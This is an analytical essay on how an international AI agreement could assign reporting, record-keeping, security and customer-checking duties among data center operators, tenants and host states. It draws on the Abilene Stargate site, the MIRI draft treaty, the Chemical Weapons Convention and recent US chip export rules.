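# Operator and tenant duties in shared cloud data centers under an international AI agreement

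## Who runs, rents and uses a shared AI data center

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network lines that keep them running. In an AI data center, most of those computers carry specialized chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, which quickly do the large amounts of arithmetic behind AI models. Filling a large data center costs billions of dollars, so companies that develop or use AI often rent the machines instead of buying them, and many customers may rent in the same data center at once. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all rent out computers this way. The industry calls this "public cloud". *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, explains that "public" here means open to anyone, as in "public house", and does not imply government involvement.

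An international agreement to limit or monitor the training of very large AI models would have to cover shared data centers, where it might concern only one job out of thousands. Someone would have to report that job, keep records of it, let inspectors in and answer for anything left out. The two obvious candidates are the company that runs the machines and the customer that runs the job. How the duties should be divided between them depends on what each controls and knows, which varies a good deal with the rental arrangement.

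### The chain of parties

Up to six parties can be involved in running and using a shared AI data center. The building owner provides the land, building, power and cooling. The hardware owner buys the chips. The operator controls the chips from day to day and grants or withdraws access to them. The operator is usually also the hardware owner, though a lender or leasing firm may hold the title. A reseller rents capacity from an operator and rents it to others. The tenant rents capacity and decides what runs on it. The tenant's own users, such as people who type questions into a chatbot, cause the machines to run computations but don't choose which machines are used. One company may have several of these roles, and some large AI developers are both operator and tenant.

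At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trains and runs its models, a different firm fills almost every role. Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure but has no other role, according to Robb's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (2025). Crusoe, a data center builder, constructed the buildings. Much of the money came from investors. Crusoe (2024) announced that funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl would sponsor the first two buildings jointly with the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Crusoe's lawyers at Husch Blackwell describe Crusoe and the same investors as joint sponsors of six more. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a release from Blue Owl's lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis, adds that JPMorgan Chase arranged construction loans and that one "hyperscaler", a very large cloud company,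 has leased the whole campus long-term.

None of these announcements names the hyperscaler, but other evidence points to Oracle. In a fact sheet marked confidential but posted on a US congressman's website, Oracle (2025) states that the campus runs on Oracle's cloud service and lists Crusoe as its development partner. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* reports that Oracle is delivering racks of Nvidia chips and that OpenAI is running training and other work on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large sites through satellite images and company filings, also lists Oracle as the chips' owner and OpenAI as their user in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

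According to its announcement, Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data center, but the public statements suggest that it operates only the building. Oracle is the company that can give a customer a rack of chips or take it back. That control matters most for an agreement about computing, so "operator" here means the company in Oracle's position. If a treaty placed duties on "the operator of the data center" without defining the phrase, they could fall on a firm that can measure the electricity but has no list of accounts.

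Abilene nearly had a reseller too. Under the original plan, Oracle was to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI to use, according to Raffetto's *Crusoe begins second phase of Abilene data center adding six buildings*. Microsoft would have been Oracle's paying customer, while OpenAI ran the jobs. Later accounts of the campus do not mention Microsoft. However, Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* reports that Microsoft acquired another Abilene site originally intended for OpenAI and Oracle, and that it owns the chips there and probably uses them as well.

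Whether Abilene has one data center or two depends on the definition. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* treats nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Abilene has two if they are counted by who owns the chips, but it may have one if they are counted by who runs the buildings and Crusoe runs both sites. This would need to be settled before a declaration to a treaty's inspectors could state how much computing power the facility holds or who rents there.

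### Forms of rental

Abilene includes every party in the chain, but it is not an example of a shared facility, since OpenAI is its only known tenant. Customers in a shared facility rent in several ways, and how much the provider can see of their work depends on the rental arrangement. The table shows common practice, but individual contracts vary.

| What the customer rents | What the provider controls | What the provider can ordinarily see |
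|---|---|---|
| Space in a building, for the customer's own machines | Power, cooling, entry to the premises | Electricity use, heat, who comes and goes |
| Whole machines | The above, plus the hardware and the network between machines | The account, the number of machines and hours, hardware faults, volume of network traffic |
| Virtual machines (software divides one computer into several that look separate) | The above, plus the software that does the dividing | The above, plus how heavily each virtual machine uses its processor and memory |
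| A managed training service | The above, plus the software that schedules and launches jobs | The above, plus when each job starts and stops, how many chips it takes, and often its logs |
| Access to a finished model | The machines and the model | Each request and each answer, within whatever privacy terms the provider has accepted |

When a landlord rents out floor space, the customer, not the landlord, is the operator, because the customer brings its own chips. A company that sells access to a finished model may control no hardware and be a tenant of a cloud provider, as OpenAI is when it runs models like ChatGPT on Oracle's cloud.

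*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) studies what cloud companies could do as go-betweens for AI regulators. It covers any service that gives customers access to hardware with enough freedom to decide what to run on it, including rented physical or virtual machines and some managed services. It excludes access to preconfigured models, which seems right for a rule about training, because somebody who only sends questions to a finished model is not building a new one. It also covers companies that keep all their computing for themselves, so that a developer cannot escape a rule by calling its use internal.

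Every operator has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. According to a fairly optimistic 2024 assessment of technical feasibility, this is probably enough to tell a large training job from other large jobs and to estimate how much computing it used. The assessment also concludes that, without direct access to the customer's code and data, an operator could not establish finer details, such as what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. It lists resistance to deliberate evasion among the problems still to solve.

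Control has a similar limit. Cutting off a customer's account is routine, and Heim and colleagues rate it highly feasible. In their assessment, an operator could not cut off one particular model while leaving the customer's other work running unless it looked inside the customer's software. An operator acting on its own can therefore stop everything a tenant does, or reduce the number of machines the tenant has, but it may not be able to single out the job that broke the rule.

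### Training, inference and FLOP

Training produces a model. The chips process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both can occupy thousands of chips for months, so an operator can't tell from a large bill alone whether a customer was training a model or using one.

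The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of calculations it took, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators have used this number to decide which developers a rule covers. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An international agreement could set its own threshold. A training run large enough to trigger duties under the agreement is a covered run.

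FLOP measures the total amount of computation, not how quickly it was done. If the work divides cleanly, a thousand chips can do in forty days what forty thousand do in one. A convenient unit for a facility's capacity is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The unit is rough because, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues caution, computing is not really interchangeable, and a chip or system that does very well at one kind of task may do much worse at another.

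### An example facility

Suppose a facility has 100,000 H100-equivalents and several thousand tenants. One tenant, an AI developer, rents 40,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. The others share the remaining 60,000, an average of 20 each if there are 3,000 of them. Their work might be anything from reading hospital scans to checking card payments for fraud. They are bystander tenants, meaning customers in the same facility whose work the agreement does not regulate.

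The facility is invented, but its size is ordinary by current standards. Epoch AI puts each of the eight buildings at Abilene at about 127,000 H100-equivalents (it counts in 8-bit arithmetic, so the comparison is approximate) and the whole campus at a little over a million, though Oracle had confirmed delivery of only six buildings by September 2026 and the rest is Epoch AI's estimate. The large tenant is not at the frontier either. If the trend in training runs holds, the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Yet 40,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at a third of their top speed would pass 10^26 FLOP. A run large enough to cross a threshold of that kind can therefore fit in part of one building and leave plenty of room for other tenants.

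Nobody outside the industry can say how common the mixture of tenants is. Some of the largest known sites, such as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and Meta's Prometheus, belong to companies that develop AI themselves, and there it may be easy to tell who is running the big job. The example is closer to the public cloud. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of six large cloud companies and found 101 "regions" (clusters of linked data centers) offering GPUs, in 30 countries. They could not find out how many chips each region held. None of the ten experts they interviewed, three of them from the cloud companies, was willing or able to give a figure.

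For those 90 days, the operator can report the tenant's name and payment details, the number of machines, the dates, and some readings from the hardware, but not what the tenant used the machines for. The tenant might have trained one very large model or a dozen smaller ones, each below the threshold, and the invoice would be the same. The tenant knows exactly what it trained, but if it has something to hide, it also has the most reason to mislead. Heim and colleagues use a similar case to show why a provider might ask a customer to report how it used the computing and then check that report against the provider's own records.

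The operator has a financial reason not to report this tenant, because the tenant takes up 40 percent of the building and the operator may lose its largest customer. If the tenant rents through a reseller, the operator knows even less, perhaps only the reseller's name and a total. The bystander tenants have nothing to declare, but their jobs run on the same network and appear in the logs an inspector would want to read.

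An inspector needs the operator's records to identify a data center's tenants and, in most cases, the tenant's records to learn what a job does. Satellite images can't replace these records. They can show the cooling equipment on a roof, which an analyst can use to estimate how many chips are below. But even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it and how much, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a passage quoted by TechSpot.

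### No agreement yet

As of late November 2026, no international AI agreement that places duties on data centers or their customers appears to be in force. The United States and China set up a dialogue in September to exchange views on risks and benefits, with a separate channel for incidents, according to both governments' statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the two presidents also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor that, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. President Trump and six American technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super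 Intelligence in September, but it is a voluntary domestic pledge. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which is a duty between a cloud company and its tenants.

Each government makes its own rules about rented chips. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

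## Which state answers for a shared facility, and how treaty duties reach companies

An international treaty ordinarily binds only the states that join it, known as state parties, and companies such as Oracle and OpenAI can't join. If a treaty obliges a government to prevent very large training runs, a company in that country usually has no new duty until the government passes a law or issues a regulation. The company then answers to its government, which answers to the other parties. If the government never acts, it breaks the treaty, but a company that carries out such a training run may have done nothing illegal.

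The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 reaches private firms through their governments. It covers ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons factories, because some industrial chemicals are also ingredients of weapons. Its treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), receives declarations and sends inspectors. Each state party has a National Authority that deals with the OPCW. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) gives guidance to these authorities, not to chemical companies. In India, plants fill in the forms and the National Authority must file them with the OPCW by fixed dates each year, according to the authority's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. Australia's statute on chemical weapons includes the whole convention as a schedule, as the text published by the Australian Government (2014) shows.

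A binding treaty can impose very few duties on companies. The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and it has no duties aimed at general-purpose models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the convention consists of principles for each party to put into its own law and lets the parties choose how to treat the private sector.

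### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, has drafted a much stricter agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body as the treaty body. They offer the text as an example and acknowledge that there is not yet the political will to adopt it. But the draft has full articles, so readers can check who would owe which duties.

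Under Article IV, each party agrees not to conduct a training run above 10^24 FLOP and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. The limit is 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the agreement. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead if the party reports it to the treaty body in advance, with the training code and data, and if American and Chinese inspectors at the facility approve it in writing.

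These thresholds are low by current standards. Running at a third of their top speed, the large tenant's 40,000 H100-equivalents in the example facility would reach the reporting threshold in under 13 minutes and the level at which training is banned in about 21 hours. Even a tenant with the average small share, 20 H100-equivalents, would pass the reporting threshold if it trained one model for about two and a half weeks. The treaty body could exempt some activities, such as medical technology. Without such exemptions, the state might have to report many runs in the same building, including some by tenants who would be bystanders under a higher threshold.

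Article V requires each party to ensure that every cluster within its jurisdiction with more than 16 H100-equivalents is in a declared facility, meaning one the state has reported to the treaty body and opened to its checks. Within 120 days, each party must also submit a register of these clusters that gives the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days. The example facility is more than 6,000 times the minimum size, so it would have to be in the register.

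Scher and colleagues mostly let the parties decide how to impose these duties on companies. They cite two American precedents, a 1998 act that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention and changes to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Article IX does require each party to have a domestic agency that can impose penalties, but that agency polices restricted AI research. The draft does not require one to police training runs or undeclared clusters.

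### What the draft leaves open

The draft defines twenty terms, but not "operator" or "tenant". Article VII does mention operators, in an optional verification method that has the operator of a cluster declare what the chips are doing. In a shared facility, the operator would often have to ask its tenants and pass on their answers.

It's also unclear who "conducts" a training run on rented machines. In ordinary language the tenant does, since it starts the run and decides what goes into it. But then a government could argue that Article IV doesn't oblige it to do anything about a domestic operator that rents chips to a foreign developer. Article VIII, which covers research, is broader and forbids parties to assist banned research, including by hosting it or providing controlled chips. In the commentary's example, a company in one country has an employee in a second country who operates chips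 in a third, and each of the three states is responsible for its part. Similar wording in Article IV would settle the matter for training runs.

A different problem with Article V is that a cluster may have no single owner. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, and the draft gives three eight-chip servers in one building as an example. Suppose three firms each put one such server in a landlord's hall. The state must declare the combined 24 chips, but each firm has only eight. An appendix to the draft requires individuals and organizations "with clusters above the CCC [covered chip cluster] threshold" to report them to their government. None of the three firms fits that description, and the landlord may not know what is in the servers.

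The register has no entry for the owner, operator or tenant of the chips. Adding a tenant entry would not be enough, because the example tenant's whole 90-day rental could fall between two updates. Article V also requires 14 days' notice of any "transfer" of AI chips, but the draft doesn't define the term. If it includes handing chips to a new tenant, ordinary cloud business could hardly continue. If it covers only sales and shipments, the user of 40,000 chips can change overnight without notice to anyone.

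These gaps would matter more after the agreement took effect, because it would create more shared facilities. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into larger monitored data centers, but could still use the chips remotely. One data center might hold hardware from dozens of owners, none of whom would be listed in the register.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, "trainers" must give the treaty body supervised access to their data, but the draft itself gives that duty to the state party. Under the draft, a developer that refused access would put its government in breach of the agreement, but would itself break domestic law only if the government had made access a legal requirement.

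*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an older draft, has the same structure but less detail. States would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. They would also report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the draft sets no minimum size for a concentration. Each state would regulate AI developers acting under its jurisdiction. This makes the tenant's role somewhat clearer than in the MIRI draft, since a developer that rents chips is still a developer. The articles on these duties don't mention cloud companies. The ban could still apply to them, because it covers "possession" of a prohibited system, and a cloud company whose disks hold a tenant's model might be said to possess it.

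### A facility in A, an operator from B, a tenant from C

Suppose the example facility stands in state A, the host state. The operator is headquartered in state B, and the large tenant is a company from state C. All three states have some basis for regulating the run. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that international law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. They add that governments may make overlapping claims over the same data center, and that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement power and the company's cooperation.

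Split arrangements like this one are common. Richardson and colleagues listed 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, using data through the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but 48 percent when measured by investment value, and 56 percent by value among projects with reported AI uses. The researchers call this an initial estimate. It is uncertain partly because they found no operator for more than half of the projects and public information about China is limited. They also counted Equinix as an operator by default, though it is only a landlord in much of its business. Still, it seems safe to say that a large share of the computing outside the United States runs under a foreign operator.

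The MIRI draft's phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction" could therefore apply to all three states. Each might have to report the same run. A and B might both register the same 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the treaty body would need the serial numbers to find the duplicates. Or each government might assume that another was doing the reporting. A treaty could avoid these problems by setting one rule for which state is responsible.

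**Territory.** Under this rule, A answers for everything in the building. Only A can admit inspectors or send the police, and a building's location is rarely in doubt. However, A may have trouble getting information, because the operator may keep its account records in B and the people who know what the run is for are in C. Some host states may also have little experience of supervising a company as large as the operator. Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries in which American firms accounted for all the investment that could be linked to an operator. If the tenant splits its run between data centers in two countries, each host answers for only half, which may fall below the threshold.

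**The operator's nationality.** B, the operator's home state, can order the operator to hand over records from all its data centers worldwide, so it could notice a run split between two of them. It can't send inspectors into A, where the facility is located, without A's consent. The operator's nationality also isn't always clear. If the operator runs the building through a subsidiary registered in A, both states can claim the company, and the treaty would have to specify whether registration, headquarters or ownership determines nationality. An operator that dislikes B's rules could move its headquarters to a state outside the agreement.

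**The tenant's nationality.** C can question the people who designed the run, and it keeps its authority over the tenant when the tenant changes cloud companies. But C has no machines to inspect and may have to rely on what the tenant tells it. The tenant can also rent through a subsidiary in another country, or through a reseller, in which case C may not learn of the rental. If the subsidiary is registered in a fourth state, that state and C may both have a duty to report.

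The effect of staying outside the agreement depends on the rule as well:

| Rule | If A is outside | If B is outside | If C is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | No state has a duty | A has the duty, but may not get the operator's records | A has the duty, but may not get the tenant's account of the run |
| Operator's nationality | B has the duty, but can't enter the building | No state has a duty | B has the duty, but may not get the tenant's account |
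| Tenant's nationality | C has the duty, but can't check the machines | C has the duty, but may not get the operator's records | No state has a duty |

A treaty can't create duties for a state that hasn't consented to it, so C would have no duties under the agreement if it stayed out. A could still regulate C's company, because the company is using machines in A. A could require the operator to get a full report from the tenant before giving it access to any chips, and order the operator to cut the tenant off if the report never came. The territorial rule therefore works fairly well for tenants from states that haven't joined. A rule based only on the tenant's nationality would exempt every developer from those states, even one that trained its model in a declared facility.

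The MIRI draft is not entirely consistent about tenants from non-party states. Article I allows only parties to carry out AI activities that are acceptable solely under international supervision, and it bars non-parties from access to them. But the commentary on Article VI accepts that non-parties might keep remotely renting chips located in parties' territory, because the treaty body would be monitoring those chips. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as an option. A government could also accept the rules without becoming a party. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan, which is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

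A host state that stays out of the agreement is harder to deal with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists this among the unsolved problems, since such a state could use its computing capacity itself or rent it to a party. The paper suggests that governments use export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. The MIRI draft has a similar measure, a presumption against selling AI chips to non-parties, but it doesn't cover the chips they already have. For those, the parties would have to rely on their authority over their own companies. B could forbid its operator to serve covered runs in A, and C could forbid its developers to rent there.

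This might cause a dispute with A. A government may try to control rentals on other states' territory, as the United States has with its new limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Other states may resist, as China's objections show. Even when all three states are parties, B might order the operator to disconnect the tenant while A orders it to keep the service running. A later section covers similar conflicts between orders to hand over customer data.

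The best single rule is probably that the host state, A, answers for the facility, and B and C have a duty to help. The MIRI draft already depends on the host state for the steps that need physical access. Inspectors approve runs at the training facility, and the state where a suspected site stands must grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a national regulator has authority over companies at home but limited reach abroad. A would therefore need B to obtain the operator's records and C to obtain the tenant's report. A could file a single report naming B and C, to avoid three reports on one run. If A were outside the agreement, the duty to report would pass to B, and if B were outside too, to C.

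### Chemical plants and operational control

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates one industrial site from another by who runs the plants, regardless of who owns the land. Its Verification Annex defines a "plant site" as one or more plants in the same place under one operational control, together with shared infrastructure such as offices, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. Five independent companies in one chemical park would therefore seem to count as five plant sites, each with its own declaration to the National Authority. The definition is less clear about a boiler house or a waste plant that serves all five.

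For data centers, this test would solve some of the problems with the MIRI draft. At Abilene, it would focus on whoever controls the chips rather than on the investors. In a hall where customers bring their own machines, each customer would have a separate site. The treaty would still have to count small sites in the same building together, or the three firms with eight chips each would all escape its rules.

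Declarations under the convention can also name the companies involved. According to the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, a state declaring a factory that once made chemical weapons must list the owners and every company that has operated it since January 1, 1946, and must give the building and structure number if the factory is part of a larger complex. These rules don't apply to the ordinary chemical industry, but a register of AI chips could include the same kind of history for owners and operators.

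The OPCW (2008) explains that a state must declare chemical weapons factories if it owned or possessed them, or if they were in any place under its "jurisdiction or control". Including "control" in an AI agreement would be useful because, without it, a government that ran its own data center on another state's territory might argue that it didn't have to declare the facility because it was outside its jurisdiction.

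The comparison does not fit tenants. A company that runs a chemical reactor both controls the equipment and knows what it is making. In a rented data center, the operator controls the equipment but the tenant knows what it is being used for, so "operational control" could refer to either company's role. If it means control of the hardware, the whole building is one site and the declaration leaves out the tenants. If it means control of the job, the example facility counts as several thousand sites, and the list of them will be out of date within an hour.

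An inspection schedule that works for chemical plants could also be too slow for cloud tenants. In India, a plant that makes more than a set amount of certain chemicals receives its first inspection within a year of its initial declaration, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemical plant will normally still be there a year later, but the large tenant in the example could rent its machines, exceed the MIRI draft's limit on the first day, copy the model elsewhere and close its account months before an inspector arrived. This kind of declaration would suit the operator and its hardware, which change slowly, but the agreement would need a separate report for each of the tenant's runs.

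### Seabed contractors and due diligence

The law of the sea offers a way to bind companies more directly. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the deep seabed beyond national waters belongs to no state. A company that wants to explore it for minerals needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, the treaty body, and a state party to sponsor it. In the contract, the company accepts the convention's rules as enforceable against itself. The Authority can fine it for violations and, for serious ones, suspend or end the contract. If the company is from one state party but another state party or its nationals control it, the convention deliberately requires both states to sponsor it.

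In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a sponsoring state must ensure that its contractor follows the rules. The Chamber interpreted this as a duty of due diligence, meaning the state must make a serious effort but doesn't guarantee the result. It has to pass suitable laws and enforce them, and a private contract with the company is not enough. If it does this and the contractor still breaks the rules, the state isn't automatically liable for the damage. The state also has duties of its own, such as taking precautions against environmental harm. The Chamber warned against sponsors "of convenience", states that companies might choose for their weak rules.

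An AI agreement could copy this for covered runs. The developer would need a permit from the treaty body and a sponsor among the parties, and it would answer to both. A tenant from outside the agreement would have no sponsor at home, so it couldn't get a permit unless it set up a subsidiary in a state party and got sponsorship there. Under a rule like the one for seabed contractors, if another state or its nationals controlled the subsidiary, that state would also have to sponsor it, but only if it was a party. The agreement would therefore need a separate rule to stop tenants from non-party states from using subsidiaries to avoid its requirements.

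The comparison between seabed contractors and cloud tenants has limits. There are only a few dozen seabed exploration contracts, each for a fixed area and normally for 15 years, while a cloud company may take on more customers than that in a morning. The treaty body could issue permits to the few tenants that plan covered runs, but only if the threshold were high enough to exempt the others and someone could detect when a tenant without a permit had started a covered run. Unlike the seabed, a data center always has a host state, and some governments would object to an international body that could fine a company or stop its work on their territory.

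Due diligence is easier to carry over. *From Compute to Coercion*, a proposal about AI-enabled influence campaigns and cyber operations, cautiously argues that cloud companies have no general due-diligence duty under international law, but that states may have one and could carry it out by regulating the companies. Under the proposal, the strictness of those regulations would depend on the severity and likelihood of the harm, and on the provider's knowledge, degree of control over the infrastructure, means and leverage over the customer. On that basis, an operator that rents out whole machines would have lighter duties than one that runs a managed training service and so sees more of each job.

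It's uncertain whether due diligence would satisfy the MIRI draft. Each party "ensures" that large clusters are in declared facilities, and the Chamber interpreted a duty to ensure a contractor's compliance as a duty to make a serious effort. However, the next paragraph of Article V requires "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, which suggests that "ensures" means something stricter. Scher and colleagues' argument that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once also supports the stricter reading. A small host state might refuse to guarantee the behavior of a foreign operator and its thousands of customers, but it could more easily promise to license the operator, check its records, inspect the building and act on warnings from B and C.

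## What an agreement can require of the operator

A host state responsible for a shared facility would probably license the operator, and the license would have to state the operator's duties. An agreement could require the operator to declare the chips and their location, secure the site, check who the customers are and who owns them, keep records of use, report the largest customers, and suspend service on a lawful order.

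Heim and colleagues describe four roles that a cloud provider could take on for regulators. A securer protects the building, the machines and the models on them. A record keeper stores information about who used which machines. A verifier checks customers' identities and compares what they say about their work with its own data. An enforcer limits or cuts off access. Airlines already fill all four roles by maintaining security plans, keeping passenger records, checking identities and refusing boarding. In this scheme, keeping records is separate from reporting to a government, because a provider can keep records for years without showing them to anyone unless a law or a warrant requires it.

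Governments have tried to give operators several of these duties, mostly in the United States. Three of the seven measures in the table are in force.

| Measure | What it asks of operators | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Report large computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Customer identification proposal (US, January 2024) | Identify foreign customers and report some of their training runs | Apparently never made final |
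| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Identify large customers, keep records, be able to shut them down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Energy Efficiency Directive (EU, 2023) | Report energy use and equipment every year | In force |
| Chip export rule (US, January 15, 2026) | Check remote users, as a condition of chip licenses for China | In force |
| Remote access rule (US, November 19, 2026) | Get a license before renting large capacity to companies from China and certain other countries | In force, open for comment until January 19, 2027 |
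| Remote Access Security Act (US) | None directly; it would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it went to a Senate committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. In November, with the bill still in the Senate, the agency issued its rule on remote access. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the agency has the authority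 for all of the rule. Several lawmakers want to attach the bill and other chip proposals to the annual military bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

### Declaring the hardware

An operator knows what chips it has because it bought or leased them, pays for their electricity and replaces them when they fail. To declare them, it would mainly have to put its inventory into a common format and keep it up to date.

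Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the US government where it was and how much computing power it had. This clause did not require a list of customers. The order initially defined a cluster as large if its machines were in one data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

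Whether the example facility meets this definition depends on which arithmetic is used. In 16-bit arithmetic, its 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 1 percent below the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips are about twice as fast and easily exceed it. The order didn't specify which to use. An agreement would have to specify one, because operators would otherwise choose the arithmetic that kept them off the list.

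The threshold was also too high to catch every building that mattered. The example tenant's 40,000 H100-equivalents are enough for a training run that developers had to report under the same order, but a cluster of that size would be below 10^20 operations per second in either arithmetic. An agreement could avoid the mismatch by starting from the run and calculating the smallest facility able to host it:

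N = F / (r × u × t)

Here N is the number of H100-equivalents, F is the size of a covered run in FLOP, r is the top speed of one H100-equivalent, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and t is the longest time a developer would plausibly spend on it. For a run of 10^26 FLOP at a third of top speed over one year, N is about 9,600. For the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, N is about 96. The draft's cutoff is lower, at 16 H100-equivalents, which leaves a margin for developers who train longer or combine several sites.

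Declaring chips is harder for an operator that doesn't own them, as in a colocation data center, where a company houses its customers' machines. EU energy law already requires reports from owners and operators of data centers, including colocation centers, with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for nearly 400 H100 chips in their servers. The required figures include energy use, temperature settings, waste heat, data traffic and the amount of data stored and processed, according to a summary quoted by Heim and colleagues. A colocation company can read some of these from its own meters, but it has to ask its customers how much data their machines store and process, or estimate it.

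An AI agreement could use the same arrangement for the three firms with eight chips each that were not covered by the MIRI draft's reporting duty. The landlord would have to ask every customer what chips it had installed, and the customers would have to answer. The landlord could roughly check the answers against its electricity readings. A customer that declared ordinary office servers but drew two megawatts, for example, would have to explain the discrepancy. But the landlord could not open a customer's cage to count the chips, so its duty should be limited to asking, comparing the answers with the meter readings, and reporting refusals.

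The comparison is imperfect because a company has much less reason to lie about its energy use than about a forbidden training run. The EU directive also exempts data centers that serve only defense and civil protection. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out the facilities that other governments might worry about most.

A declaration can become wrong when chips move. Nvidia said recently that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its technology for tracking where chips are, according to The Standard. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A host state could compare the import figures with the operator's inventory.

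### Securing the site

Security matters to an agreement because a thief who copies a finished model doesn't need to carry out a covered run and can use the copy on undeclared chips. Operators already use guards, cameras, firewalls, software updates and barriers between customers' work to protect against theft. Heim and colleagues judge that these measures, together with good practice by the customer, will stop most opportunistic attackers but are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

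An agreement could therefore set a higher standard for buildings capable of hosting a covered run. One model is FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, which has stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. Another is the Data Center Validated End-User authorization, created in 2024. It let a foreign data center receive American chips without a separate license for each shipment, once US officials had approved its security and customers. The November rule abolished it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An operator license under an AI agreement might closely resemble that authorization, with inspectors from the treaty body joining the review.

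An agreement should require the operator to secure the building, the hardware, the network and the separation of tenants, and leave the rest to the tenant. The operator can't secure everything, because tenants choose their own passwords, decide which employees can reach a model and write much of the software that handles it. If a tenant's employee carries the weights out on a disk, the operator may still have done everything the agreement required.

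### Checking customers and their owners

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity and ultimate owners before service begins. Operators can check names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and login IP addresses, but a customer can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which investigate high-risk clients more thoroughly and sometimes commission intelligence reports on the people behind a company. An operator could do this for the one tenant that rents 40,000 H100-equivalents, but not for 3,000 bystander tenants.

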